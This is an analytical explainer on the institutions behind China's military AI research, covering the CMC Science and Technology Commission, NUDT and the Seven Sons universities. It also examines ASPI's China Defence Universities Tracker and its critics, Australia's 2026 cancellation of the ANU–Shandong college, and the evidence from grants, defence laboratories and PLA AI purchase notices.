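# China's military science commission, the National University of Defense Technology and the defence universities in military AI

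## Who directs military research: the Commission, NUDT and the Seven Sons

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, draws research on artificial intelligence and computing from three kinds of institution. The CMC Science and Technology Commission, an office of the high command, guides and funds frontier research. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a military-run university in the southern city of Changsha. The Seven Sons of National Defence are civilian universities with deep ties to the arms industry.

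The science commission and NUDT belong to the military, under the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs and which commands the armed forces. The Seven Sons belong to a government ministry. This difference affects how to read the evidence on their military ties, because an officer at NUDT works under orders, whereas the PLA has to reach a civilian professor at one of the Seven Sons through a contract, a grant or the ministry.

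### The Commission

The CMC Science and Technology Commission (hereafter the Commission) was created in the 2016 reorganisation of the high command. Until then, four general departments ran the PLA, and one of them, the General Armament Department, was responsible for weapons. Xi split the four into fifteen organs directly under the CMC. The General Armament Department became the CMC Equipment Development Department, alongside the new Commission.

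The Commission and the Equipment Development Department both have research in their remit. Tai Ming Cheung (2023) described the division between them for a US congressional commission in *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China’s Defense Modernization*. The department is the military's main organisation for developing, testing and buying arms, and it also writes the classified national strategy for weapons development. The Commission is responsible for the strategic management of defence research and for promoting home-grown innovation and military–civil fusion. Roughly, the department handles weapons and the Commission handles the science that might lead to them, some of which it funds through its own grant programmes. The exact boundary between their remits is not public. Cheung thought it almost certain that rival constituencies fight over money when officials draw up the five-year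 defence plans.

Military–civil fusion is the policy of linking China's civilian economy and research with its military. *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development* is an English version, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), of an official Chinese plan for 2016–2020. Its introduction defines the term as a mutually reinforcing flow of technology and other resources between the civilian and military sectors. Some official documents have since dropped the phrase. As Cheung noted, the national five-year plan for 2021–2025 no longer used it, but still called for joint civil and military development in AI, quantum technology, space and several other fields. The phrase's absence from a recent Chinese document is therefore weak evidence that the policy has lapsed.

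The PLA uses the term intelligentization for rebuilding its forces and command around AI. It is the third in a series, after mechanization, which stands for large, low-tech ground forces, and informatization, which stands for smaller forces that fight through networks. Cheung put a large majority of PLA units in the mechanized category as late as 2023, which suggests that most of the PLA was still far from intelligentized.

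CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general and former director of the Commission, as calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake" competitors "on the curve". The idea is that a change of technology makes the leading military's older advantages worth less, much as a bend gives a trailing racing driver a chance to pass. Overtaking would depend on the United States adapting less well than China, and Liu's phrase gives no reason to expect that. The remark is good evidence of what the Commission's director hoped for, but no evidence of how far the PLA had progressed.

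Commentators often compare the Commission to DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which was founded in 1958 after Sputnik and contributed to the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. Both are concerned with early-stage technology, but the Commission does more than run research projects. Cheung lists among its duties overseeing defence research as a whole and promoting a national policy on industry and science. Kim (2026), in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, also warns against treating the two as equivalents, and adds that primary sources on the Commission's budget, staff and projects remain limited. Kim is a lawyer whose self-published survey relies on other people's research, so it should not carry much weight alone. However, Cheung similarly notes that China publishes no official budget for defence research and development.

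The Military Science Research Steering Committee (also translated as "Scientific Research Steering Committee") has at least as good a claim as the Commission to be called China's DARPA. On 24 July 2017 the state broadcaster CCTV revealed, in a documentary about reform, that the committee had started work earlier that year. According to The Diplomat's *China Reveals New Military Technology Agency*, the committee was modelled on DARPA, and the documentary cited DARPA's record in arguing for more military innovation. The committee reports directly to the CMC and is separate from the Commission, and the two bodies together make up the "top-level architecture" of military innovation.

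The committee's work was unclear even then. The Diplomat could only suggest possible roles, such as spotting promising projects early or advising the CMC on where to put research money. If the committee does those things, it is closer to DARPA than the Commission is. Anyone who attributes a programme to "China's DARPA" should say which body they mean.

The Commission's current director is hard to identify. Its last two known directors were Liu and Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, an expert on command-and-control information systems. In August 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed Zhao's name and profile from its list of members, and Liu's name no longer appears on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list. Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reports that there was no official announcement. Caixin's Chinese-language report, *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历*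 (2026), calls Zhao the former director and names no successor. No name has emerged elsewhere, though the CMC may well have filled the post quietly.

The CMC, one level above the Commission, is even more depleted. On 28 August 2026 China formally removed two generals from it, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, after investigations into suspected violations of discipline and law. Zhang had been second-in-command. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that the removals left two active members, including Xi, on a body that once had seven. Cheung's 2023 list of officials with real influence over future weapons included the head of the Commission and the CMC's executive vice-chairman. After so much turnover, statements of priority from Liu's or Zhao's time at the Commission may no longer reflect its current priorities.

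### NUDT

NUDT began in 1953 as the PLA Military Academy of Engineering in Harbin, in north-eastern China, and the CMC was directly in charge of it from the start. More than 300 Soviet specialists helped build it up before China and the Soviet Union fell out in the 1960s. In 1970, when a Soviet attack seemed possible, the main body of the school moved south to Changsha. It took its present name in 1978.

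Some departments became universities in their own right or joined other institutions instead of moving to Changsha, so NUDT shares its origins with some civilian universities. Harbin Engineering University, one of the Seven Sons, is the obvious example. According to that university, Li Xiang, then president of NUDT, led a delegation there, stressed the two schools' shared origins and proposed wide cooperation in training and research. These origins make such contacts easy but do not put the Harbin school under military command.

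In 2017 the PLA merged five more military colleges into NUDT, covering international relations, defence information, communications, electronic engineering, and meteorology and oceanography. The university now has eleven colleges, including computer science, systems engineering and "intelligence science", which here means machine intelligence. It has about 2,000 teaching staff and 14,000 to 16,000 students, depending on the count, more than half of them undergraduates. The merger made NUDT larger and more varied, so counts of its papers or partnerships from before and after 2017 are not directly comparable.

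NUDT is best known abroad for its supercomputers. In 2015 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List of foreign bodies to which US exports need a licence.

NUDT's leaders come from within the armed forces. The August 2026 update to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker* names Lei Yongjun as the new president. Lei previously headed the Rocket Force Engineering University, which serves China's missile force, and had long worked with NUDT. In September 2024 Caixin reported that Chen Guoqiang, a lieutenant general from the CMC's discipline inspectorate, had become political commissar, the Party's senior officer at the university.

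NUDT is easy to confuse with the PLA National Defense University in Beijing. Both are military universities under the CMC and both produce writing on AI, but the Beijing university trains the PLA's most senior commanders, according to the notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a translated article by two of its scholars. One of the two, Hu Xiaofeng, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so the university does have technical people. Still, its essays on future war mainly show how officers think about AI, and NUDT is the place to look for engineering research.

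### The Seven Sons

"Seven Sons" is a nickname for seven universities that all formally belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

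The same ministry contains the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), the civilian agency that oversees the defence industry. As Cheung explained, the published defence budget leaves out most research and development money, which the state sends through SASTIND itself, special weapons programmes and subsidies to arms firms.

The Chinese government's *部属高校教育事业发展规划* (2016), a development plan for the ministry's universities covering 2016–2020, shows how the ministry steers them. The plan makes service to national defence the basis of their development. It also requires a review of each university every five years, and the results affect the appraisal of the university's top Party and administrative leaders and its next round of performance funding. The CMC has no role in that review, so a university president who neglected defence work would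 answer to the ministry.

The military is still an important customer. Between 2011 and 2015 the ministry's universities received 55.3 billion yuan for research, 90 per cent more than in the previous five years. Their defence research funding, for work such as key weapons technologies and the development of particular weapons, grew by 150 per cent. These growth rates imply that the defence share of their research funding rose by about a third, although the plan does not give the share itself. Nearly 60,000 graduates went to defence employers over the same years, around 35 per cent of those who went straight into work.

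None of this is specific to AI. The plan mentions what "intelligent" warfare will require of weapons, and its priority fields include cloud computing, cybersecurity and quantum information, but not artificial intelligence. The Seven Sons' defence ties grew out of work on aircraft, ships and ordnance, so a strong tie does not show that a university does military AI.

Records of these ties also refer to defence key laboratories and security credentials. A defence key laboratory (Defense Science and Technology Key Laboratory) is the highest grade of military research laboratory, and a university, a company or the PLA may host one. The ministry's universities had 21 of them at the end of 2015, as well as 19 lower-grade "defence key discipline laboratories". Security credentials, which come in three grades, clear a whole university or company to do classified weapons work. ASPI lists Harbin Institute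 of Technology at "Top Secret" and Peking University, which is not one of the Seven Sons, at "Secret". A credential does not show how much classified work an institution does or in which field.

The lines of authority look like this:

| Body | Answers to | Task |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission | CMC | Guides and funds frontier defence research |
| Equipment Development Department | CMC | Develops, tests and buys weapons |
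| NUDT | CMC | Military teaching and research |
| SASTIND | Industry ministry, under the State Council | Oversees the defence industry |
| Seven Sons | Industry ministry, which includes SASTIND | Civilian teaching and research, with a large defence share |

The Communist Party stands above both the military and the ministry, and in 2023 it created a body to work across them, the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose name is easily confused with that of the military's Commission. In *China Is Making a Play for Global Techno-Security Leadership*, Cheung (2024) described the Party's body as a secretive organ in charge of the science and technology critical to China's economic and national security, tasked with mobilising civilian and military researchers. Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* identifies its head as the vice-premier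 Ding Xuexiang, a civilian, whereas the known directors of the military's Commission have been a general and an admiral. The abbreviations also overlap, as Cheung used "CSTC" in a list of CMC organs in 2023 and for the Party's new body in 2024. Where a source mentions only a "science and technology commission", the date and the name of its head are the safest way to tell which one it means.

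## Institutional records: the China Defence Universities Tracker

Much of what outsiders know about the Seven Sons' military ties comes from the China Defence Universities Tracker. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think-tank in Canberra, launched this database in November 2019. Alex Joske, then an ASPI analyst, led the work and wrote the accompanying report.

### How ASPI built the database

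Joske's team spent 2019 reading Chinese-language web pages, most of them from universities and government agencies. Many universities were open about their defence work, presumably because they were proud of a new laboratory or credential. Beijing Institute of Technology, for instance, announced on its website in 2006 that it had passed the examination for its secrecy credential.

For each institution, the team looked at which agency supervised it, what defence laboratories and officially designated defence research areas it had, and what level of security credential it held. They also noted ties to arms companies, foreign export restrictions and any known involvement in espionage or cyberattacks. They then rated each institution low, medium, high or very high risk. The rating reflects how close an institution is to the military and security agencies, and so how likely it is that they could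 use a foreign partner's work for their own ends. It does not measure the quality of the institution's research.

ASPI's 2019 totals break down as follows:

| Type of institution | Very high | High | Medium or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA institutions | 52 | – | – |
| Security and intelligence bodies | 8 | – | – |
| Defence industry conglomerates | 12 | – | – |
| Civilian universities | 20 | 23 | 44 |
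| All 159 entries | 92 | 23 | 44 |

Only 20 of the 92 institutions that the Tracker rated "very high risk" are civilian universities, the kind that a foreign university would normally have as a partner. Another 52 are PLA institutions, including military universities such as NUDT, 12 are groups of companies and eight are security bodies. Press reports soon described all 92 as universities, including a 2019 Canberra Times report that the Tracker named 92 Chinese universities as a "very high risk". Times Higher Education's *Warning over ‘collaboration risk’ Chinese universities* (2019) correctly counted 87 civilian universities among almost 160 institutions.

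ASPI's opponents made the same mistake. The Pearls and Irritations article *Undue influence?* (2020) described all 159 entries as universities, and a commentary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, carried by 2LT, accused ASPI of maliciously listing 92 of them.

ASPI included institutions in the Tracker because they had military or security links, or a known connection to espionage or human rights abuses. It rated 43 of the 87 civilian universities in the database, almost half, as high or very high risk. Because of how ASPI selected them, that proportion can't be applied to Chinese universities in general.

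The Tracker also left out many universities with defence ties. More than 150 universities held security credentials by November 2017, so at least 60 of them were not among the 87 in the Tracker. A university's absence from the Tracker therefore doesn't show that it does no classified work.

### What the records show about the Seven Sons

The Seven Sons are seven of the 20 civilian universities in the top risk category. Joske thought "defence universities" described them better than "civilian", and he supported this mainly with the figures on jobs and money.

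More than 10,000 of the universities' graduates went into the defence sector each year, just under 30 per cent of those who found work. Northwestern Polytechnical had the highest share, at 41 per cent. Among new PhDs the share was as high as half. These figures come from the universities' own employment reports for 2017 or 2018. The overall share is a little lower than the roughly 35 per cent that the ministry's development plan gave for 2011–2015.

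"Defence sector" is a broad category here. Harbin Institute of Technology's report included the arms conglomerates, the nuclear weapons programme, some suppliers of key components, every university under the industry ministry, and the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, which makes airliners. A Harbin graduate who took a teaching job at Beihang would apparently have counted as a defence recruit. The figures are good evidence that the Seven Sons supply the arms industry with staff, but they do not show how many graduates design weapons or work on AI.

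The Seven Sons spent 13.79 billion yuan on research in 2016, and ASPI put the defence share of their research spending at about half. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 1.973 billion yuan on defence research in 2018, or 52 per cent of its research budget. Beihang's share was roughly 60 per cent. Joske pointed out that the Harbin sum, about A$400 million, was not far below the Australian defence department's science and technology budget of just under A$469 million. These figures are probably the strongest evidence in the 2019 report, because they record money spent rather than agreements signed. However, the published totals do not divide defence research by field, so the amount spent on AI cannot be worked out from them.

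The team also found evidence about individual researchers. A Chinese study estimated that more than half of the academics at the Seven Sons had worked on defence projects, and hundreds of their scientists sat on PLA advisory committees. One was Pan Quan of Northwestern Polytechnical, an expert in automatic target recognition, the use of machines to pick out targets from sensor data. Pan's university biography listed three such committees, with parts of two names blanked out. Readers can learn more about military AI from such a biography than from a university's total defence budget, but the report includes few of them.

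### Agreements and laboratories beyond the Seven Sons

Joske's team found that SASTIND, the defence industry agency, or its predecessor had signed 101 agreements since 1999 for the "joint construction" of 61 other universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. Under these agreements, SASTIND works with the body that runs the university, usually the education ministry or a local government, to build up the university's defence research. Some universities had several agreements. At least 38 of the 101 date from 2016.

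The education ministry and local governments were still the main supervisors of the 61 universities, so Times Higher Education went too far in describing them as having become subordinate to SASTIND. The agreements are also plans, which could fail. According to one of the universities, SASTIND wanted each of them to have five to eight defence disciplines and one or two defence laboratories by 2020. Joske doubted that it would fully succeed, but the plan had clearly made progress: SASTIND had approved at least 280 defence disciplines at 53 universities since 2015, an average of just over five each. The funding was modest, with one university expecting about 7 million yuan for each discipline.

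The team identified more than 160 defence laboratories in civilian universities. They included 39 defence key laboratories, out of 74 that existed nationwide by 2009, and 53 defence laboratories under the Ministry of Education, a type that nobody had studied before. Universities usually call the ministry's laboratories "B-category" laboratories or leave out the word "defence", so their names reveal little about their purpose. It is unclear which military office has supervised the defence key laboratories since the 2016 reorganisation. Joske guessed in a footnote that the Equipment Development Department and the Commission might share the job, which would give the Commission a direct link to civilian universities.

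The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, has strong defence ties even though it is not one of the Seven Sons. The Party's Central Committee named it one of seven "defence industry academies" in 1961. It has been the subject of three SASTIND agreements since 2000, and in 2006 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the country's leading maker of military electronics, became one of its supervisors. It had at least seven defence laboratories and ten designated defence research areas, in subjects such as signal processing, anti-jamming and radar-absorbing materials. About 30 per cent of its research spending in 2015 went to defence, and 16.4 per cent of its employed graduates in 2017 joined the defence sector.

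Those shares are well below those of the Seven Sons. But in 2012 the United States put the Chengdu university on its Entity List as an alias of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. ASPI inferred that the university had acted as a proxy for the weapons programme. A check limited to the Seven Sons would have missed the university.

### AI in the 2019 report and the later updates

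The 2019 report contains very little about AI. Joske mentioned it in connection with laboratories that some universities share with the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, and with a joint centre CETC set up at the University of Technology Sydney. A footnote also cites a paper on pursuit-and-evasion games that used deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. One co-author was a scientist from China's main developer of intercontinental missiles, which is a company, not a university. None of the Tracker's indicators measured AI research, so such evidence has to come from papers, contracts and purchase notices.

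The first big update, in May 2021, added 15 civilian universities. *How China’s military–civil fusion policy ties into its push for world-class universities* (2021), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, gave AI examples from the update. Minzu University of China and Xinjiang University ran joint research institutes with iFlytek, a speech-recognition company under US sanctions, and worked on speech and face recognition. These examples involve AI for surveillance of ethnic minorities and provide little information about the PLA.

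ASPI relaunched the Tracker in September 2025 with more than 180 institutions. According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), the Tracker now ranked more than 40 of them by their research in critical technologies, with Beihang in the world's top ten for several, including drones. These rankings are the Tracker's closest measure of technical strength, but they count high-impact research whether or not it has a military use. The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* acknowledged that China had historically been slower to turn such research into working technology, although ASPI thought that new technology-transfer centres on campuses were making this faster.

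In the relaunch, ASPI also found that leading Chinese universities had greatly increased their research partnerships with Russian institutions since 2019. It worried that the results might help Russia in Ukraine, but it did not document any transfer of technology to the front. ASPI also revised its risk ratings to reflect closer ties between universities and arms companies, so the 2019 totals no longer describe the current database.

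ASPI has updated the tracker almost monthly since April 2026, when it added a section on collaboration with Iran. In September it added eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau and 16 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including those for automation, computing technology and software. These additions took the total past 200. AI also appears in the tracker more often than it did in 2019. The November update listed a computer vision laboratory among Northwestern Polytechnical's major defence laboratories, and earlier updates added a joint laboratory at Beihang for industrial "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls machines. A laboratory's name shows its field, but not what it has built or whether the PLA uses its work.

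### Objections to the Tracker

Critics of the Tracker often begin with the US State Department grant that funded its 2019 launch. Pearls and Irritations put the grant at $190,000. ASPI discloses the funding and says it produces the Tracker independently, under its own editorial rules. The grant is a fair reason to ask why ASPI chose this subject and how it framed the risks, but a weaker reason to doubt the figures on graduates and budgets, which came from Chinese universities and official statistics.

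The ratings are harder to defend. ASPI publishes the factors behind them but not the full matrix that combines them, though it invites inquiries. It also adjusts ratings case by case. Shanghai University, for example, is rated high risk partly because of its links to China's territorial claims in the South and East China Seas, which have little to do with weapons research. The first sentence of each entry explains the rating, but an outsider still cannot recalculate it. Two universities may have the same rating for different reasons, so for most purposes the facts in an entry are more useful than the rating.

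Those facts have also become harder to check, because some of the Chinese government and university pages that the Tracker cited disappeared after its 2019 launch. ASPI had tried to archive its sources, and it has kept the dead links, with a note, because some are the last public trace of a university's clearance level. Keeping them is reasonable, but where no archived copy survives, readers have to rely on ASPI's account of what the page said.

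The Tracker was also free until the 2025 relaunch. Most of it now requires a subscription, so fewer people will be able to spot mistakes. ASPI's *Frequently asked questions* attributes the change to the cost of regular updates and others' habit of republishing its research. Three full profiles remain free: Harbin Institute of Technology, Peking University and Shanghai University.

The most serious objection to the Tracker is that governments use it as a blacklist. ASPI says it is neither a blacklist nor a tool for profiling individuals. Yet Joske's 2019 report recommended that Australia build the Tracker into its visa screening and use it to vet applicants for research grants. To do either, officials would probably have to judge individuals partly by their university.

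In 2020, according to an article in Pearls and Irritations, the Australian Research Council, which awards federal grants, wrote to universities telling them to investigate academics with connections to institutions that ASPI had rated high risk. It did so shortly after a newspaper had named 32 academics, in fields that included orthodontics and sea ice ecology. The council's chief executive later told a Senate committee that she knew of no breaches of defence export controls. She also confirmed that the Group of Eight, which represents Australia's leading research universities, had doubts about the accuracy of ASPI's research. ASPI had to apologise publicly over one academic who had no links to any Chinese government research programme. The article is openly partisan, but the exchanges it quotes took place in parliament.

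A Canadian visa officer made more limited use of the tracker when refusing to let a Beihang graduate take up a PhD place in microfluidics, the handling of tiny volumes of fluid. The officer cited ASPI's very high risk rating for Beihang but said the Beihang degree was not enough on its own, and also relied on the applicant's field and on reports that China uses students to gather information. The Federal Court of Canada upheld the refusal in *Yuekang Li and The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). University Affairs' *A ‘precrime’ has been prevented*, a critical opinion piece, pointed out that the student's prospective supervisor had two degrees from Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, and had gone on to a distinguished career in Canada.

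### The dispute over the ANU–Shandong college

Australia went further on 10 August 2026, when the foreign minister, Penny Wong, ordered the Australian National University (ANU) to end its joint science college with Shandong University. She also stopped a University of Queensland project with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neither partnership involved AI. The college taught undergraduates mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and the project studied plant proteins that might relieve pain.

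Pearlman (2026) reported in *Australia's scrapping of university deals with China prompts security debate* that Wong gave no reasons beyond a general appeal to national security and the protection of sensitive research. The most likely trigger was the United States' decision in late July to add Shandong University to a list of foreign institutions whose collaborations the Department of War may not fund. Brendan Walker-Munro, a research security expert at Southern Cross University, thought this had prompted Australia's decision. Springer Nature Communities' *Why a bachelor's programme fell to national security fears* reported that Julian Hill, the assistant education minister, had also pointed to the American reassessment.

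Shandong University is also in the Tracker. In 2019 it was one of the 61 universities with SASTIND agreements and hosted three of the education ministry's defence laboratories. ASPI has reportedly warned of the university's links to the nuclear weapons academy. Nobody has reported that the Tracker led to Wong's decision.

Brian Schmidt, who approved the college in 2018 as ANU's vice-chancellor, said that it had no research capability and posed "almost no risk". Times Higher Education's *Canberra cancels foreign teaching and research deals* (2026) also reported that he trusted the security agencies but asked for someone inside the system to argue the universities' side. Sun (2026) described "consternation" across the sector. The Group of Eight's chief executive, Vicki Thomson, was more relaxed. She said that ANU had signed with a university that was not on a list at the time, and "maybe it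 is now". ANU said that no enrolled students would be affected.

The disagreement is about whether to judge the project or the partner. The Springer Nature piece argues for judging the project, on the grounds that basic science teaching is harmless whoever the partner is. The argument for judging the partner is that a university abroad can rarely see where its knowledge goes next. Joske argued in 2019 that universities should weigh both, and that they understood the technology much better than they understood their partners. According to ASPI's own guidance, a small college seeking a partner for a summer language course, for example, need not worry much about military ties. An undergraduate science college is closer to that example than to a weapons laboratory, so Schmidt has the stronger argument on the public evidence, though the government may know something it has not disclosed.

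Walker-Munro found the reasons for both cancellations unclear but backed tighter security, and wanted universities to make such decisions before the government had to. James Laurenceson, who directs the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, feared that universities would take away the simpler message that research with China is itself a problem. BusinessToday's *China Urges Australia Not To Use National Security To Restrict Education, Research* (2026) quoted China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, who accused Australia of trying to "overstretch" national security to suppress normal cooperation. It then emerged that Chinese police had taken the passports of ANU academics and PhD students for several hours during a teaching visit to Shandong in May 2024 (UTS, 2026). A database of defence laboratories would not record this kind of risk to staff.

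On 20 August parliament widened the minister's powers. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Stronger safeguards for Foreign Arrangements* (2026) says that the law keeps Australia open while managing risk, and that universities must now assess whether research projects could harm the national interest. This includes collaborations that academics arrange between themselves. Times Higher Education's *Enhanced research veto powers rushed through Australian parliament* (2026) reported that the law does not define "national interest", the new ground for a veto, and Walker-Munro noted that universities get neither reasons nor a right of appeal. Eight of the 11 submissions to the parliamentary inquiry had asked for more clarity about the term. The committee replied that economic, technological and security questions are now so closely linked that a test based on foreign relations alone could miss some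 risks.

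## Grants, laboratories and purchases

A security credential shows that a university is allowed to do military work, and a grant or contract shows that someone paid for some. The Equipment Development Department, the industry ministry and individual PLA units have their own money, so the payer is not always the Commission, and a payment from one of these bodies is not evidence about the others.

### The Commission's grants

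Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, described the Commission's funding routes in *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation*, published in The Diplomat in October 2020. An important one since 2018 had been the National Defense S&T Special Innovation Zone, which, despite its name, appears to be a research funding programme. The Commission's innovation bureau sponsors it, and a "rapid response" group manages it, with staff from the CMC and the city government of Shenzhen, the technology hub in southern China. The programme aims to bring civilian researchers and resources into defence projects.

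In April 2020 the programme put out an open call for "Spark Topics". Applicants had to propose something innovative and potentially disruptive, meaning it might have key military uses, change how forces fight or help China take the lead in a technology. Most AI research with a plausible military use would fit that definition, but Clay did not list any winning topics. The programme also opened an office in Beijing's Haidian district to receive proposals routinely.

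The Commission held its first open day that September. It had accepted 755 ideas from the public, online and by post, and 44 people from universities, institutes and companies came to discuss theirs with its leaders. It wanted younger researchers, organisations from outside the arms industry and "intelligent military technologies", among other things. Nobody signed a contract on the day, and the number of ideas that later received money is not public. The Commission planned to repeat the event every month. This information is six years old, so the programmes may have changed.

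The Equipment Development Department started a similar effort at about the same time, adding a "Rapid Support" page to its procurement website where outsiders could propose projects, including ones to adapt civilian technology for military use. Clay thought the timing suggested some coordination with the Commission but could not establish a direct link. The department is the sponsor of any university that wins money through the page.

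Acknowledgements in published papers are more direct evidence of the Commission's funding. *Analysis of Layout of U.S. Defense Pre-research in Field of Data Intelligence* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2020) credits a "strategic pilot" programme of the Commission and gives a project number. Two of the four authors worked at a research institute of CETC, the military electronics group, and the others were from Tsinghua University's School of Social Sciences and the PLA National Defense University in Beijing.

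The paper is about AI research but contains no experiments or new algorithms. The authors picked ten AI projects from DARPA's budget documents, on subjects such as machine common sense and AI that can explain its conclusions. By their count, DARPA's spending on such work would rise from $409 million in the 2020 fiscal year to a requested $459 million in 2021. They advised China to strengthen its basic research, end its dependence on foreign technology and find military uses for the results. In their view, Chinese military AI suffered from weak core code and frequent flaws in its algorithms.

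According to the paper's statement of contributions, the CETC authors designed and wrote it, while the Tsinghua author collected and organised material. The paper is therefore good evidence that the Commission paid for studies of its American rivals but weak evidence that it funds AI research at Tsinghua, a difference that a count of acknowledgements by university would not show.

A staff page at China University of Mining and Technology lists a more recent Commission-funded applied research project, which began on 1 December 2025 and was due to finish on 30 November 2026. Its category is "GF", a common abbreviation of *guofang*, or national defence. The project belongs to the school of information and control engineering, a field that overlaps with AI, but asterisks replace the title, so it may not be about AI. The entry shows that the Commission was still funding work at a civilian university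 five years after Clay's article.

Neither Tsinghua nor the mining university is one of the Seven Sons, but two records are too few to show whether the Commission prefers to fund universities outside the group. They also don't show how much it gives NUDT.

### The industry ministry's contest

The Seven Sons have their own route to sponsors through the ministry that runs them. In 2026 the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute under the ministry, issued an advance notice of a national innovation contest, 中国电子信息产业发展研究院's *关于举办2026新域新质创新大赛的预通知* (2026). Its only addressees are the Seven Sons. The ministry supervises the contest, and the institute organises it with the city of Qingdao. No military body, including the Commission, is named as an organiser.

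Each of the ministry's universities could submit 20 projects of its own choosing, 140 in all, by 25 August. In a second track, customers post problems and teams compete to solve them. Companies can also enter the contest, in a separate group.

AI and "unmanned and counter-unmanned systems" are two of the nine fields. The AI field is largely civilian in tone, with topics such as computing networks and specialised models for manufacturing, energy and medicine. More of the military content is under networks and information, where the organisers asked for target recognition, decision aids and intelligent jamming to support "new-quality combat power" and command in complex environments. In the unmanned field, they asked for cheap, quickly built drones, vehicles and boats, software to coordinate groups of machines, and ways to stop hostile swarms. Searching the notice only for "artificial intelligence"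 would miss much of this content.

Only the university group has cash prizes, and the notice gives no amounts. The organisers also promised to recommend winners to large purchasing departments and help suitable ones get onto approved supplier lists, which may be worth more than the prizes. They said that work on the customers' problems could become part of national research plans. A contest entry is therefore a way to seek a sponsor, and only a later contract or grant would show that it had succeeded.

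### The defence key laboratories

Defence key laboratories are a longer-term commitment than prizes or one-year projects. China set up the first of them in 1991, and they receive more funding than any other class of military laboratory. The most detailed public guide is the directory *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), which covers 98 laboratories in more than 700 pages. Matthew Bruzzese of BluePath Labs wrote it for the China Aerospace Studies Institute.

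The directory started from a list of 60 laboratories that was circulating online and apparently came from a Chinese government website that has since disappeared. The institute removed duplicates and laboratories that had lost their status, then profiled the remaining 56 in 2023. It found 42 more in public sources for the 2025 edition. Most of these had published little about themselves, which is probably why the earlier search missed them, and there may be others it has not found. University laboratories tend to be more open than company ones, and military laboratories are the least open, so the directory probably has more information on a laboratory at one of the Seven Sons than on one at NUDT.

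A spreadsheet titled *CASI database of China's National Defense Industrial Base* lists the host of each laboratory. It is undated and includes a few laboratories that have since lost their status, so it does not match the 98 exactly. It lists six laboratories at NUDT and 24 at the Seven Sons, one of them marked "possible". The industry ministry's own figure for its universities was 21 at the end of 2015, which suggests that the spreadsheet is roughly right.

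Judging by their names, six of these 30 laboratories are the most relevant to computing, AI or unmanned systems:

| Laboratory's field | University | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel and distributed processing | NUDT | None listed |
| Precision guidance and automatic target recognition | NUDT | Shenzhen University |
| Information technology | NUDT | Institutes of CETC and the missile maker CASIC |
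| Special technology for drones | Northwestern Polytechnical | None listed |
| Underwater information and control | Northwestern Polytechnical | An institute of the state shipbuilder |
| Military underwater intelligent robots | Harbin Engineering | None listed |

Half of NUDT's laboratories are in the table, compared with only three of the 24 at the Seven Sons. The other 21 work on subjects such as helicopter rotors, tank transmissions, fuses and heat-resistant materials, and none of the 24 has "artificial intelligence" in its name. A ballistics laboratory may well use machine learning, but a count of defence key laboratories is a poor proxy for the Seven Sons' work on AI.

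Some relevant laboratories are also outside both groups. The school of AI and automation at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, has one for processing images taken at several wavelengths.

Foreign partners may not recognise these laboratories, because many have English names that sound less military. The English name of Harbin Engineering's robotics laboratory omits the word "military", and NUDT's computing laboratory has appeared as the "National Laboratory for Parallel and Distributed Processing". The institute compiled the directory partly to alert Americans to such laboratories' attempts to work with US institutions. It did not try to assess the quality of their research.

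### What the PLA buys

Contracts are closer to use than grants are, because a buyer has specified a product and chosen a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown's CSET, covers 2,857 public notices of AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The buyer was the PLA in most cases and a state arms company in some of the others. The published totals do not separate the Commission's purchases from those of the rest of the military.

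The team found the notices by searching for Chinese keywords. It then classified each one twice, once with a longer list of keywords and once with a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. The team defined AI broadly, including any award that "may involve" AI systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection and processing of data, but excluding anything medical. Virtual-reality training, drones and smart manufacturing could all count. The total is therefore better read as the PLA's spending on AI and related areas than as a count of AI systems.

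Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Purchases seem to be growing. The number of notices rose by about 20 per cent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their value rose by 12.5 per cent. Some of the data for early 2023 is missing, so the two full years cannot be compared.

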